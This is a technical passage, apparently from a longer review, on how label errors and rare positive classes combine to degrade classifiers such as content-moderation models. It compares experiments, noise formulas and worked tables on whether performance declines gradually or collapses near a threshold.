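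The datasets were also unusually easy. Before adding any errors, the researchers filtered out suspect records, about a quarter of the total. The classifiers then averaged an AUC of 0.99 and an F1 of 0.94 on the rest. Cleaning first is sensible because it keeps the injected errors from mixing with existing ones, but it probably also removed correctly labelled modules that were hard to classify. Content moderation has many such borderline cases.

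The results look flat between the last two rows because the last row omits the worst case. Folleco and colleagues left out the combination of 50% noise with every flip falling on a positive, since no positives would remain to train on. The last row therefore averages four ways of dividing the errors instead of five. If a forest trained without positives scored an F1 of 0 and an AUC of 0.5, including it would lower the last row's averages from 0.59 and 0.95 to 0.47 and 0.86.

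These results are strong evidence that a modest number of errors can do great harm when the experimenter bases that number on the size of a small class, but they are not evidence of compounding, because the tables contain no comparison with balanced data. The datasets vary in how rare their positives are, but also in size and subject, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of rarity. One dataset has only 20 positives, so a noise level of 10% changes four of its labels.

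Khoshgoftaar's group at Florida Atlantic University later varied more of these factors, training over a million models with eleven algorithms (Van Hulse, Khoshgoftaar and Napolitano, 2011). The experiments changed dataset size, class balance, noise level and the division of errors between the classes. Every factor strongly affected performance, and some algorithms were much more stable than others. These effects alone don't show that the factors compound, because each could affect performance separately.

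### Does the harm begin at 40%?

An experiment on twelve bioinformatics datasets with different degrees of imbalance found what looks more like a threshold. The researchers again started from clean data and added errors. When the number of errors was no more than 40% of the size of the minority class, the datasets were nearly as easy to learn from as the originals, whichever class the errors fell on. Above 40%, it mattered which class the errors fell on, especially in the more imbalanced datasets.

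The 40% figure may reflect the experiment's design more than the classifiers' behavior. In the formula that Folleco and colleagues used, a noise level of 20% produces errors equal to 40% of the positives, and the next noise level produces errors equal to 60%. If the bioinformatics experiment used the same steps, 40% is the last level at which the damage looked small, and serious harm could begin anywhere between 40% and 60%, either gradually or suddenly.

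Grouping results can create a boundary too. Abu Shanab, Khoshgoftaar and colleagues (2014), in *How ranker and learner choice affects classification performance on noisy bioinformatics data*, also damaged twelve clean datasets and then worked with three levels of difficulty: easy, moderate and hard. A score that declines steadily will seem to jump when it crosses from one such group into the next. (Random forest was the least sensitive to label errors of the six algorithms in that study, and logistic regression did worst.)

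The software data show no jump at 40%. Random forest's F1 fell 6 points as errors rose from 20% to 40% of the positives, 12 points in the next step and 15 in the one after. The support vector machine's F1 fell about 11 points in every step, and naive Bayes's fell between 2 and 4. Random forest's AUC fell only 0.3, 0.6 and 1.4 points over the same steps, so 40% could look harmless by that measure, and perhaps 60% as well. No level in the table looks safe by the support vector machine's F1.

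Averages can hide steeper drops. In Folleco and colleagues' plots of individual combinations, random forest's AUC fell only at the highest noise level, and only when more than half of the errors were on positives. RIPPER changed little at a noise level of 10%, but at every higher level its ability to separate the classes dropped sharply once a quarter or more of the errors were on positives. Because the noise levels are ten points apart, the plots can't show whether performance collapses suddenly or declines steeply, but they do show that the steep decline starts at different points for different classifiers.

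Other experiments found different limits. *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels* trained models on microscope images of tissue. Performance held up until 10% of the labels were wrong on a yes/no diagnosis, and until 20% were wrong on tasks with several possible labels. *Using machine learning to predict and analyze complex trait diseases* simulated patients and relabelled some of the sick as healthy. AUC declined moderately, staying above 0.9, until 10% of the sick had the wrong label, and fell faster after that.

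The studies disagree partly because they divide the number of errors by different totals. The tissue study divides by all labels, the disease simulation by the number of sick people, and the bioinformatics study by the size of the minority class, though it counts errors in both directions. Errors equal to 40% of the minority class amount to 20% of all labels when the classes are equal, 4% when a tenth of the data is positive, and 0.4% when a hundredth is. In a set of 100,000 messages with 1,000 positives, the 40% limit is 400 errors. Mislabelling 0.5% of the harmless messages would exceed that limit by producing 495 false positives.

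### Which errors do more harm

In the count-based experiments, labelling positives as negative usually seems to hurt performance more than labelling negatives as positive. On the software data, random forest's F1 averaged 0.88 when all the errors were negatives labelled positive and 0.54 when all were positives labelled negative. In the twelve bioinformatics datasets, errors in the minority class reduced performance much more than errors in the majority class once the imbalance was high and the errors exceeded 40%.

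The same pattern appears in much larger and more imbalanced data. In *Learning from Highly Imbalanced Big Data with Label Noise*, Johnson, Kennedy and Khoshgoftaar (2023) used three sets of healthcare claims, containing millions of records, in which as few as 0.1% were fraudulent. They simulated 29 patterns of label noise in each set and trained four popular algorithms on each pattern. Labeling fraudulent claims as legitimate reduced AUPRC the most. Shifting the label errors from one class to the other raised the algorithms' accuracy on one class and lowered it on the other.

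These results seem to contradict the earlier calculation, in which false labels caused most of the harm when positives were rare. That calculation's estimate of surviving information can resolve this. Let *r* be the number of errors divided by the number of positives, and suppose positives are very rare. If every error is a missed positive, the remaining positive labels are fewer but all correct, and the share of information kept is 1 − *r*. If every error is a false label, all the true positives keep their labels but are mixed with mislabeled negatives, and the share kept is 1 / (1 + *r*). When the classes are equal in size, the two kinds of error are equally harmful by symmetry, and the share kept is (1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*).

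| Errors as a share of positives (r) | Rare positives, all errors are missed positives | Rare positives, all errors are false labels | Equal classes, either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 83% | 67% |
| 40% | 60% | 71% | 43% |
| 60% | 40% | 63% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 56% | 11% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

With equal numbers of errors, missed positives are the more harmful kind. The difference is negligible at 20% and grows with each step, but it disappears in balanced data. The bioinformatics researchers observed a similar pattern, including that the location of the errors begins to matter only at higher levels. The formula reproduces this pattern with smooth curves and no threshold at 40% or any other level.

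When the two error rates are equal, the order reverses and false labels do more harm. In the example of 100,000 messages with 1,000 positives, missing 5% of the positives leaves 95% of the information, while mislabelling 5% of the negatives leaves about 16%. One missed positive does slightly more harm than one false label, but there are 99 negatives for every positive. At that base rate, mislabelling 0.25% of the negatives loses as much information as missing 20% of the positives.

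The experiments and the arithmetic agree once noise is measured on the same scale. Folleco and colleagues counted errors relative to the number of positives, and the 40% limit in the bioinformatics study is defined the same way. The healthcare-fraud result also makes most sense if errors were counted this way. At a base rate of 0.1%, flipping 1% of each class would produce about ten false positive labels for every correct one, and it would be surprising if missed fraud still did more damage than those false positives. Khoshgoftaar worked on both the software study and the fraud study, which makes a shared convention plausible.

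The finding that missed positives are the worst kind of error refers to the damage each error does. In a random sample of traffic where harm is rare, however, most errors will probably be harmless examples labeled as harmful, so those are still the ones to correct first. They also take less work to find, because they are all in the small positive class.

Even when the error counts are equal, the ranking depends on the measure. When all the errors in the software data were missed positives, random forest had its lowest average F1, but its AUPRC was 0.94, higher than the 0.85 it scored when a quarter of the errors were false labels. Part of that increase is another effect of the omitted combination, since the averages for missed positives alone lack the highest noise level. Part may be real, because every remaining positive label is correct when the only errors are missed positives. A forest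 can then still learn what faulty modules look like and rank them near the top, even if few score above 0.5. Logistic regression showed no such increase.

Label errors don't always hurt. *Learning Imbalanced Data with Beneficial Label Noise* introduces a method that deliberately adds label noise to imbalanced data, and it outperformed competing methods on synthetic and real datasets. Deliberate errors are very different from an annotator's accidental ones, but the result shows that the noise level alone doesn't determine the damage.

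### Varying rarity and noise together

Gu and colleagues came closest to a real test of compounding, in the experiment where noise did more harm as the classes grew more unequal. They had imperfect models label images for two tasks, one using tissue samples and the other photographs of cats and dogs. They then discarded images to create training sets of the same size with different class ratios.

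Because the images were labelled before any were discarded from one class, the error rates within each class should have stayed roughly the same. This was therefore a rate-based experiment, unlike the software and bioinformatics studies, and contamination could rise as the classes became less balanced. With a 10% error rate in both classes, for instance, going from equal classes to nine negatives per positive raises contamination from 10% to 50%. Gu and colleagues measured growing damage, as expected from this arithmetic.

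The changing balance of the test data could account for a good part of that growth. Suppose a classifier trained on clean labels catches 80% of positives and flags 2% of negatives, while one trained on noisy labels catches 75% and flags 4%. On a balanced test set, their precision is 98% and 95%, a gap of 3 points. If only a tenth of the test set is positive, the same two classifiers have a precision of 82% and 68%, a gap of 14 points. Gu and colleagues measured performance with AUPRC and a related average of precision, both of which vary with test balance in this way.

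Gu and colleagues kept the total size of their training sets constant, so the number of positives fell along with the proportion of positives. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of having few positives from the effect of having many negatives. They also found that noise harmed models without pretraining more than pretrained ones. Since many safety classifiers start from a pretrained language model, noise may harm them less than it harms a network trained from scratch.

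In *CLIMB*, the largest recent benchmark, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of rarity and noise separately. They compared 29 methods for imbalanced data on 73 real datasets, with decision trees as the underlying classifiers. To add 10% noise, they relabelled 10% of the smallest class and gave that class's label to an equal number of other examples, so the apparent class sizes stayed the same. To add imbalance, they removed examples from the smallest class. For a plain decision tree, 10% noise reduced performance about as much as a 500% imbalance setting, which on their scale means keeping only a fifth of the smallest class.

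That is more damage than the information estimate suggests. When positives are rare, swapping 10% of them for negatives should leave about 81% of the information, whereas keeping a fifth of them leaves 20%. The mismatch probably arises because a decision tree can create a separate branch for a single mislabelled example and then misclassify every other example that falls into it, while the estimate assumes a model that averages over many examples.

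Liu and colleagues introduced imbalance and noise separately and left their combination to future work. The datasets range from about 2 to 578 examples of the largest class for each example of the smallest, so the benchmark could be used to compare the effect of noise at different levels of imbalance. But the noise results are averaged over all 73 datasets, so they don't show whether the more imbalanced ones lost more performance. Even if they did, rising contamination couldn't be the reason, because equal swaps keep contamination at 10% in every dataset.

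*When Noisy Labels Meet Class Imbalance on Graphs* (2025) varies both imbalance and label noise, but only one at a time. It classifies items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. The researchers changed the imbalance in five steps with the noise ratio fixed at 0.3, then changed the noise from 0.1 to 0.5 with the imbalance fixed at 0.7. Every method got worse as either problem increased, but this design can't show whether the two compound. To test that, the researchers would have needed to change the imbalance at a second noise level and compare the slopes. The choice of method again mattered when the noise varied. On one network, the paper's own method led a rival by 1.55% at the lowest noise ratio and by 9.78% at the highest.

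*Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels*, a September 2026 paper on training objectives, combines severe imbalance with label noise. Its largest class is nominally 100 times the size of its smallest, and each label has a 20% or 40% chance of being replaced. At these rates, mislabeled examples from large classes can outnumber the genuine examples in small ones. Suppose a ten-class dataset has 5,000 examples in its largest class and 50 in its smallest, and wrong labels are spread evenly. At a 20% rate, about 111 examples from the largest class alone would be mislabeled as the smallest, more than twice the number of genuine ones. All the noise experiments use the same imbalance, with no balanced comparison, so they can rank training objectives under these conditions but can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the combination.

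One recent experiment seems at first to contradict the idea that rare positives and noisy labels are a dangerous combination. In *A comparative study on the noise sensitivity of binary classification*, Khudhair and Fazekas (2025) generated 2,000 artificial examples, 10% of them positive, and flipped up to 32% of the labels at random. At the 32% rate, about 81% of the examples labeled positive are actually negative before any cleaning. Their system, which filters out suspect examples and generates new positives, still had an F1 of 0.907 at that rate, compared with 0.923 without noise.

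This F1 probably gives most of its weight to the negatives. It can't be the F1 for the positive class, because a value of 0.92 would require the classifier to catch at least 86% of positives with few false alarms. The geometric mean of its recall on the two classes would then be above 0.9, but Khudhair and Fazekas report 0.64 without noise and 0.54 with 32% of labels flipped. If the classifier got nearly all the negatives right, these figures imply that it caught roughly 41% of positives without noise and 30% at the highest noise level. The reported F1 almost completely hides both the poor initial recall and its substantial drop.

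Rarity and noise are also hard to vary independently, because label noise can change the apparent balance of the classes. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) produces label errors by degrading images. In a collection of everyday images with ten classes, changing the brightness hardly affected how often each label occurred, but pixelating the images shifted the labels toward a few classes. More severe degradation often made the imbalance worse. Training methods that coped with another kind of feature-dependent noise could fail on the noise from degraded images at the same error rate.

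The older experiments have a similar problem. When Folleco and colleagues relabelled 80% of the positives as negative, a dataset with 12.6% positives would have appeared to contain only 2.5%. Any resulting harm therefore combined the effects of wrong labels and a smaller labelled class. The equal swaps in *CLIMB* avoid this problem, but they exclude the lopsided errors that real annotators make.

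*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) used a set of tissue images in its ordinary form and in a long-tailed version, in which some classes are much smaller than others. The long-tailed version was given feature-dependent label noise at rates of 20% and 50%. On the ordinary dataset, every noise-handling method in the class-by-class comparison beat standard training in every class. On the long-tailed one, two of those methods still had higher overall accuracy than standard training but did worse on the rare classes. This is an interaction between rarity and noise, but it concerns how much the methods help, not how much damage the noise does without them.

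## The case for a sharp threshold

The experiments on rare classes tested noise levels too far apart to show whether performance declines gradually or collapses, but there is a theoretical reason to expect a collapse. As label errors increase, a classifier's scores shift gradually, but its decision whether to flag a message changes only when that message's score crosses the cutoff. If many messages cross at about the same noise level, performance will hold up until that level and then drop sharply.

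### When the wrong label becomes the likelier one

As shown earlier, content with a true probability η(x) of being harmful receives a positive label with probability η̃(x) = (1 − *m* − *f*)η(x) + *f*. Given unlimited data, a flexible enough classifier learns this probability exactly. At a cutoff of 0.5 it then flags whatever is more likely than not to carry a positive label, so label errors alter its decisions only by changing which label is more likely. Under symmetric noise, the chance of a positive label moves as follows for three messages:

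| Labels flipped | Message 90% likely to be harmful | Message 60% likely to be harmful | Message 10% likely to be harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| 30% | 66% | 54% | 34% |
| 45% | 54% | 51% | 46% |
| 49% | 50.8% | 50.2% | 49.2% |
| 51% | 49.2% | 49.8% | 50.8% |

Up to 49% noise, the classifier makes the same decisions as it would with clean labels. At 51% it reverses all of them.

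As the noise rate *f* rises from 0 to 45%, the share of the original signal left in the labels, 1 − 2*f*, falls steadily from 1 to 0.1. But the ideal classifier's accuracy depends only on whether any signal is left, which is why Zhu and colleagues call the transition abrupt and expect performance to drop suddenly beyond it.

They also prove that symmetric noise is the only kind that preserves the best decisions for every possible dataset. If the true labels are never ambiguous, the noise only has to leave the correct label more common than any single wrong one for each kind of content. With two classes, this means annotators must be right more than half the time on each kind of message, harmful or harmless.

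The more accurate of two trained classifiers will also, on average, disagree with fewer of the noisy labels at any level of symmetric noise below 50%. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) sets out the relevant result, which Angluin and Laird published in 1988: at noise rate *f*, a classifier's expected rate of disagreement with the labels is *f* + (1 − 2*f*) times its true error rate. At 40% noise, classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 10% would be expected to disagree with 41% and 42% of the labels, so the gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 1.

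### Tipping points in theory and experiment

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, calculate the noise level at which performance should collapse for any number of classes. If errors are spread evenly over all the wrong labels, this tipping point is (*K* − 1)/*K* for *K* classes. With ten classes, 90% of the labels can be wrong before the correct one stops being the most common. If the errors in each class fall on only *s* of the wrong labels, the tipping point is *s*/(*s* + 1), regardless of the number of classes. It is lowest, at 50%, when all the errors in a class go to one wrong label. A safety classifier with two labels has only one wrong label for each class, so its tipping point is 50% under both formulas.

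Oyen and colleagues also derive an S-shaped curve for accuracy on clean test labels. With the settings they use to plot it, the two-class formula gives 90% accuracy at 40% noise, 88% at 45% and 45% at 50%. The steepness depends on a constant in the approximation that they are free to choose, so the curve shows where accuracy should fall but not how abruptly.

Their experiments put the fall in roughly the right place. They trained small neural networks on artificial data with up to ten classes and 100 examples per class, raising the noise in steps of 10 points. Accuracy held up under evenly spread errors and then dropped steeply, at a point that depended on the number of classes. They also trained larger networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, using several methods designed to cope with wrong labels. The results for one of these methods, CleanLab, which removes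 examples it judges to be mislabelled, show the tipping point moving as the theory predicts:

| Wrong labels that each class's errors fall on (s) | Predicted tipping point | Accuracy at 20% noise | At 40% | At 60% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 88% | 83% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 67% | 89% | 86% | 73% | 8% |
| 5 | 83% | 89% | 87% | 82% | 51% |

This is the best experimental evidence for a threshold whose position can be calculated in advance. It is weaker evidence that the threshold is sharp, because the noise levels are 20 points apart. A steady decline from 83% accuracy at 40% noise to 22% at 60% would produce the same top row as a sudden drop at 50%. Other methods also lost accuracy well before the threshold. When each class had one alternative, accuracy with symmetric cross-entropy, a training penalty meant to tolerate label errors, fell from 86% at 20% noise to 57% at 40%.

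Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test on handwritten digits, with ten classes and errors spread evenly. Accuracy began to drop sharply at about 90% noise, compared with about 50% in their two-class simulation. But no class was rare in any of these experiments.

### How rarity raises the bar

Rarity enters through the cutoff. On noisy labels, a cutoff of one half corresponds to a true probability of (½ − *f*)/(1 − *m* − *f*). Because true probabilities already include the base rate, the effects of rarity and noise have to be separated to see what each contributes. The likelihood ratio of a message is how many times more common such messages are among harmful content than among harmless content. Multiplying it by π/(1 − π) gives the odds that the message is harmful. At a cutoff of one half, the classifier therefore flags a message only if

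likelihood ratio > [(1 − π)/π] × [(1 − 2f)/(1 − 2m)]

Rarity sets one factor and label noise the other, and the two multiply. With no false labels (*f* = 0), the bar is:

| Missed-positive rate (m) | Base rate 50% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 22.5 | 248 | 2,498 |
| 45% | 10 | 90 | 990 | 9,990 |
| 50% | out of reach | out of reach | out of reach | out of reach |

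At a 1% base rate and with clean labels, a message must be 99 times as typical of harmful content as of harmless content before the classifier flags it. If annotators miss 45% of positives, it must be 990 times as typical. Once they miss half, even a message that is certain to be harmful has at most a 50% chance of a positive label, so the classifier flags nothing. This happens at the same missed-positive rate in every column. A lower base rate increases the evidence needed to flag a message at each noise level below that point, but doesn't change the rate at which flagging stops.

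To turn the bar into recall, we can put it into the formula of Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué, in place of the number of negatives per positive. Suppose *D*, which measures how clearly the data separate the classes, is 4. The ideal classifier then catches these shares of harmful content:

| Missed-positive rate (m) | Recall at a 50% base rate | Recall at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 80% |
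| 30% | 96% | 73% |
| 40% | 94% | 67% |
| 45% | 92% | 61% |
| 49% | 85% | 45% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |

Both columns show a plateau followed by a collapse. At a 1% base rate, the first 30 points of noise lower recall by 7 points, and the last 5 lower it by 61. The two defects also compound each other's effects. A missed-positive rate of 45% lowers recall by 19 points when positives are rare and by about 5 when the classes are equal.

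At a 1% base rate, a missed-positive rate of 50% makes only 0.5% of all labels wrong, so a dataset with 99.5% correct labels could be exactly at the breaking point. Natarajan and colleagues point out that their model of class-dependent noise also covers training sets of known positives and unlabelled examples. A company would have such a set if it counted all user-reported conversations as positive and all others as negative. If users report fewer than half of the harmful conversations, *m* is above 50%, even if almost all of the positive labels are correct.

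False positive labels have the opposite effect and lower the bar. With no missed positives and a 1% base rate, the bar drops from 99 to 9.9 when *f* is 45%, and the classifier flags everything when *f* reaches 50%. Under symmetric noise, the two effects cancel because 1 − 2*f* equals 1 − 2*m*, so the bar stays at 99 for any noise level below 50%. For example, flipping 30% of all labels at a 1% base rate makes about 98% of the positive labels wrong but doesn't change the ideal classifier's decisions.

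Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, tested this prediction in a simulation where 10% of examples were positive and 30% of labels were flipped. They trained support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label each example by a vote among the most similar training examples. Both were relatively robust to the noise, especially with large training sets. But the lowest possible error rate was 7.0%, and a classifier that labelled every example negative would have an error rate of only 10%, so a collapse would barely show in this measure.

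The error of the third method in the simulation, linear discriminant analysis, stayed well above the best possible even with large samples. This method fits one bell-shaped distribution to each class and draws a straight boundary between them. Cannings and colleagues prove that symmetric noise doesn't change the boundary's angle but usually shifts its position when one class is more common than the other. In their example, the formula they derive for unlimited data implies that recall falls from 46% with clean labels to 34% at 10% noise and 16% at 30%. Noise at these levels doesn't change which label is more likely for any example, but the method cannot represent the mixture of distributions that the wrong labels create, so it loses recall long before noise reaches 50%.

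### When the noise is uneven

The breaking point of 50% applies to content for which annotators make errors at a uniform rate. To see what uneven errors do, let *m*(x) and *f*(x) be the two error rates for content *x*. Cannings and colleagues prove that, for content more likely than not to be harmful, the best decision survives if *m*(x) + *f*(x) is below 1 and

m(x) − f(x) < (2η(x) − 1)(1 − m(x) − f(x))

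If annotators miss some harmful messages but never label a harmless one as harmful, the classifier stops flagging messages that are certain to be harmful when the miss rate reaches 50%, those that are 90% likely to be harmful at 44%, and those that are 60% likely at 17%. The threshold is therefore sharpest when harm is easy to recognise. In data full of borderline cases, decisions would change one group at a time over a wide range of miss rates.

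Labeling errors that vary with the content are not necessarily a problem in themselves. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives conditions under which such errors leave the best decisions or the ranking of content unchanged. Cannings and colleagues explain that the best decisions stay the same if, for each kind of message, annotators mislabel harmful and harmless examples at the same rate and that rate is below 50%.

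This turns one threshold into many local ones. Suppose harmful content comes in five equally common kinds, an ideal classifier could identify all of them without error, and annotators never label harmless content as harmful. They miss the hardest kind 1.8 times as often as they miss harmful content on average, and the next hardest 1.4 times as often. As annotators become more careless, the classifier stops detecting the hardest kind when the overall missed-positive rate reaches 28%, the next hardest at 36%, and any kind of average difficulty at 50%. Recall falls by 20 percentage points with each kind lost. With hundreds of kinds instead of five, overall recall would decline gradually, even though recall for each kind would still drop sharply at its own threshold.

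Diochnos calculates how few concentrated label errors it takes to mislead a classifier that must give every example in a group the same label. To make it wrong on 1% of all content, an attacker needs to flip only slightly more than 0.5% of the labels, by targeting just over half the examples in groups that make up 1% of the data. If those groups were the whole harmful class at a 1% base rate, this would be the same as labelers missing just over half the positives.

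The case for a sharp threshold depends on the attacker's freedom to choose which examples to mislabel. Diochnos contrasts this attacker with a weaker one, who can only flip or leave alone labels that are selected at random, each with the same probability below 50%. Against the weaker attacker, the amount of data that guarantees a good classifier under symmetric noise is still enough.

In the artificial data of Oyen and colleagues, the most harmful labeling errors were far from the true boundary between classes, where they could create a false one. These errors significantly lowered accuracy even when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. The experiment with photographs used a milder kind of feature-dependent noise, based on visual similarity. Averaged over the methods, accuracy was lower than under class-dependent noise at the 20% and 40% levels but declined more gradually. At 60% noise,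 with errors going to one alternative label, accuracy was often higher under feature-dependent noise. With MixUp, which trains on blends of images, it was 42%, compared with 12% under class-dependent noise.

Errors close to the boundary may be far less harmful for a rare class than errors spread across all the data. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan, 2026) studies a bell-shaped cloud of data in which a straight boundary cuts off a small positive class at the edge. The average position of the examples with the rarer label shows which way the boundary faces. Symmetric noise adds mislabelled examples from all over the cloud, which pull that average back toward the centre. When errors become rarer with distance from the boundary, most of the mislabelled examples are near the edge. These examples also lie in roughly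 the right direction, so they help to locate the boundary.

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the method of Mazumdar and colleagues needs a number of examples equal to the number of features divided by the base rate when noise fades with distance from the boundary. For 1,000 features and a 1% base rate, that is 100,000 examples, the same as with clean labels, even if labels right at the boundary are almost random. Under symmetric noise well above the base rate, the requirement grows with the inverse square of the base rate, so the best known efficient method needs about 10 million examples to reach an error comparable to the base rate. The requirement doesn't grow this way if symmetric noise is no larger than roughly the base rate. Careful annotators who hesitate only over borderline messages could therefore do much less harm than careless ones with the same overall error rate,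 although real messages are unlikely to be distributed so neatly.

The plateau disappears if nothing limits where the errors fall. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that in the worst case the unavoidable error is proportional to the average noise rate. Every wrong label, including the first, can then do harm, so a sharp threshold requires some regularity in the errors.

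### When longer training starts to hurt

Training can produce a different kind of critical noise level. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Learning with Noisily Labeled Data*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2021) study a network trained on a mix of correctly labelled examples and examples labelled by coin toss. During the first pass through the data, the coin-toss labels push the network's scores up as often as down, so it learns mainly from the correct labels. On later passes, it can start to memorise the random labels.

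Xu and colleagues prove that further training keeps the error on clean data low as long as the share of random labels is below a critical level. They argue that above that level, long training can undo what the network learned in the first pass.

The proof gives a sufficient condition for safety, so exceeding the critical level doesn't guarantee harm. The level also rises with the number of training examples and depends on constants that are unknown for a real network. Comparing it with other noise rates requires care because a label assigned by coin toss is correct half the time, so a set with 40% random labels has only about 20% wrong ones.

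This critical level marks the point where additional training changes from helpful to harmful, and close to that point it makes little difference either way. Performance would drop suddenly only if the harm grew very quickly just beyond that point, which the theorem doesn't establish. The analysis also doesn't address rare positives specifically, though coin-toss labels would be especially damaging to them. At a 1% base rate, assigning 20% of labels by coin toss would make about 92% of the positive labels wrong.

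### What a cliff at 50% depends on

This argument assumes an ideal classifier with enough data to tell a 49% chance of a positive label from a 51% chance. The guarantee that Diochnos presents shows how much data that can take. Suppose a developer chooses among a million candidate rules, one of which is perfect, and wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. At a 1% base rate, that error rate could still mean missing a tenth of the positives. With up to 40% symmetric noise, the guarantee requires 875 million examples. Fewer may be enough in practice, but with realistic amounts of data, chance variation makes the threshold less sharp.

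The collapse also depends on keeping the classifier's cutoff at 0.5. When annotators miss 50% of the positives but label no negatives as positive, the ranking of examples by score is unchanged, so a lower cutoff would recover much of the lost recall.

Finally, developers can calculate the threshold only if they know the pattern of labeling errors, which they rarely do. An overall missed-positive rate of 30% could be well below the threshold for most kinds of harm but above it for one.

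## The case for gradual decline

The argument for gradual decline is that the tipping-point theorems, though correct, apply only to unlimited data. In a finite training set, chance variation can blur the tipping point enough that performance declines gradually instead of collapsing.

### One threshold, with unlimited and limited data

Two papers on synthetic training data analyse nearly the same problem but reach different results about how performance declines. In both, an AI model labels the examples and gets some wrong, a filter discards part of the data, and a linear classifier is trained on the rest. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) proves that, when the number of examples grows without limit, the classifier agrees with the best possible one on 100% of content if the share of wrong labels is below a critical level, and on 0% if it is above. The paper attributes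 this sudden drop to the unlimited data.

El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data*, let the number of features grow in proportion to the number of examples, so that the data never pin down every feature. They arrive at the same critical level:

ε* = (1 + ρ/φ)^−1

Here ε is the share of wrong labels before filtering, ρ is the share of wrongly labelled examples the filter keeps, and φ is the share of correctly labelled examples it keeps. Half of the surviving labels are wrong when ρε = φ(1 − ε), and solving for ε gives the formula. With no filter, or with one that discards examples at random, ρ equals φ and the critical level is one half. In the example the paper plots, the filter keeps 30% of the wrong labels and 80% of the correct ones, which raises the critical level to 73%.

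With limited data, accuracy declines smoothly on both sides of ε*, where it crosses 50%, the level of random guessing. The decline gets steeper as the number of examples per feature rises, and in the limit it becomes the jump that Feng and colleagues found. A classifier may therefore become useless well before ε*.

Both proofs assume that the two classes are equally common, and there is little other evidence. El Firdoussi and colleagues trained a chatbot on pairs of safer and less safe answers and swapped the answers in 10% or 50% of the pairs, but two noise levels are too few to show the shape of any decline. Feng and colleagues trained a network to calculate properties of matrices from answers that were mostly wrong. The network's accuracy rose as the filter applied to those answers improved, and a perfect filter nearly doubled it, a much smaller change than a jump between 0% and 100%.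 But that task has no yes/no answer, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it.

### A worked example

A simpler model shows what causes the slope. *d* now stands for the number of features in each example and *n* for the number of training examples. Positives scatter around a point μ and negatives around −μ, with standard deviation 1 in every direction. The distance from the origin to μ, ‖μ‖, is 2. The classes are equally common, and each label flips with probability ε.

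The classifier multiplies every training example by its label (+1 or −1) and takes the average. With clean labels, this reverses the negatives, so all the examples point roughly toward μ. The classifier then flags new content on the same side of the origin as the average.

Flipped labels make some examples point the wrong way, which shrinks the average from μ to (1 − 2ε)μ. The scatter of the examples also adds a random error to the average, with a variance of 1/n in each feature and d/n in total. Flipping labels doesn't reduce this error. The resulting accuracy is about

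Φ( (1 − 2ε)‖μ‖² / √((1 − 2ε)²‖μ‖² + d/n) )

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The more general analysis by El Firdoussi and Seddik reduces to this formula when training heavily penalises large weights.

| Labels flipped (ε) | d/n = 0.01 | d/n = 1 | d/n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 96% | 86% |
| 10% | 98% | 95% | 82% |
| 20% | 98% | 94% | 76% |
| 30% | 98% | 89% | 69% |
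| 40% | 97% | 77% | 60% |
| 45% | 96% | 65% | 55% |
| 49% | 77% | 53% | 51% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If d/n were zero, 1 − 2ε would cancel out of the formula, and accuracy would stay at 98% until exactly half the labels were wrong. With 100 examples per feature, accuracy still stays nearly flat and then collapses, and it is 97% at 40% noise. With one example per feature, the decline is more gradual, and accuracy at 40% noise is 77%. With ten features per example, the curve is close to a straight line.

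Label noise has the same effect here as a smaller dataset. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by 1 − 2ε shows that *n* noisy examples are equivalent to (1 − 2ε)²*n* clean ones. Zhu and colleagues derived the same ratio for the worst case.

In this model, a decline can be early or steep but not both. With d/n at 1, accuracy falls from 90% to 75% as noise rises from 29% to 41%. With d/n at 0.01, the same fall happens between 47.9% and 49.1% noise. A hundred times more data makes this range ten times narrower but also moves it ten times closer to 50%. If accuracy fell to 75% by the time 30% of labels were wrong, it would already have dropped below 90% at about 3% noise.

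The best argument for expecting a gradual decline in practice is that random label flips in balanced data can't cause a steep fall over most of the range of real-world error rates that Song and colleagues cite (8.0% to 38.5%). LeanGuard's shallow, almost straight decline up to 30% noise is consistent with this, although one model can't confirm it. The argument doesn't apply to uneven errors because they have local thresholds.

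### When positives are scarce

The published versions of this model either have balanced classes or assume that the midpoint between the classes is known in advance, so its implications for rare positives are an inference. That inference replaces the single average with the difference between the average labelled positive and the average labelled negative. The random error in that difference depends mostly on the smaller group, so a set of 1,000 positives and 99,000 negatives has about as much random error as a balanced set of 4,000 examples.

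False labels then enlarge the small group with harmless examples. This reduces its random error but shrinks the gap between the groups much faster. Suppose there are 100,000 training examples with 1,000 features, and the cutoff sits halfway between the true centres of the two classes. The accuracy on each class is then about:

| Labels flipped | 50% positives | 1% positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 97% |
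| 5% | 98% | 95% |
| 10% | 98% | 92% |
| 20% | 98% | 84% |
| 30% | 98% | 74% |
| 40% | 97% | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

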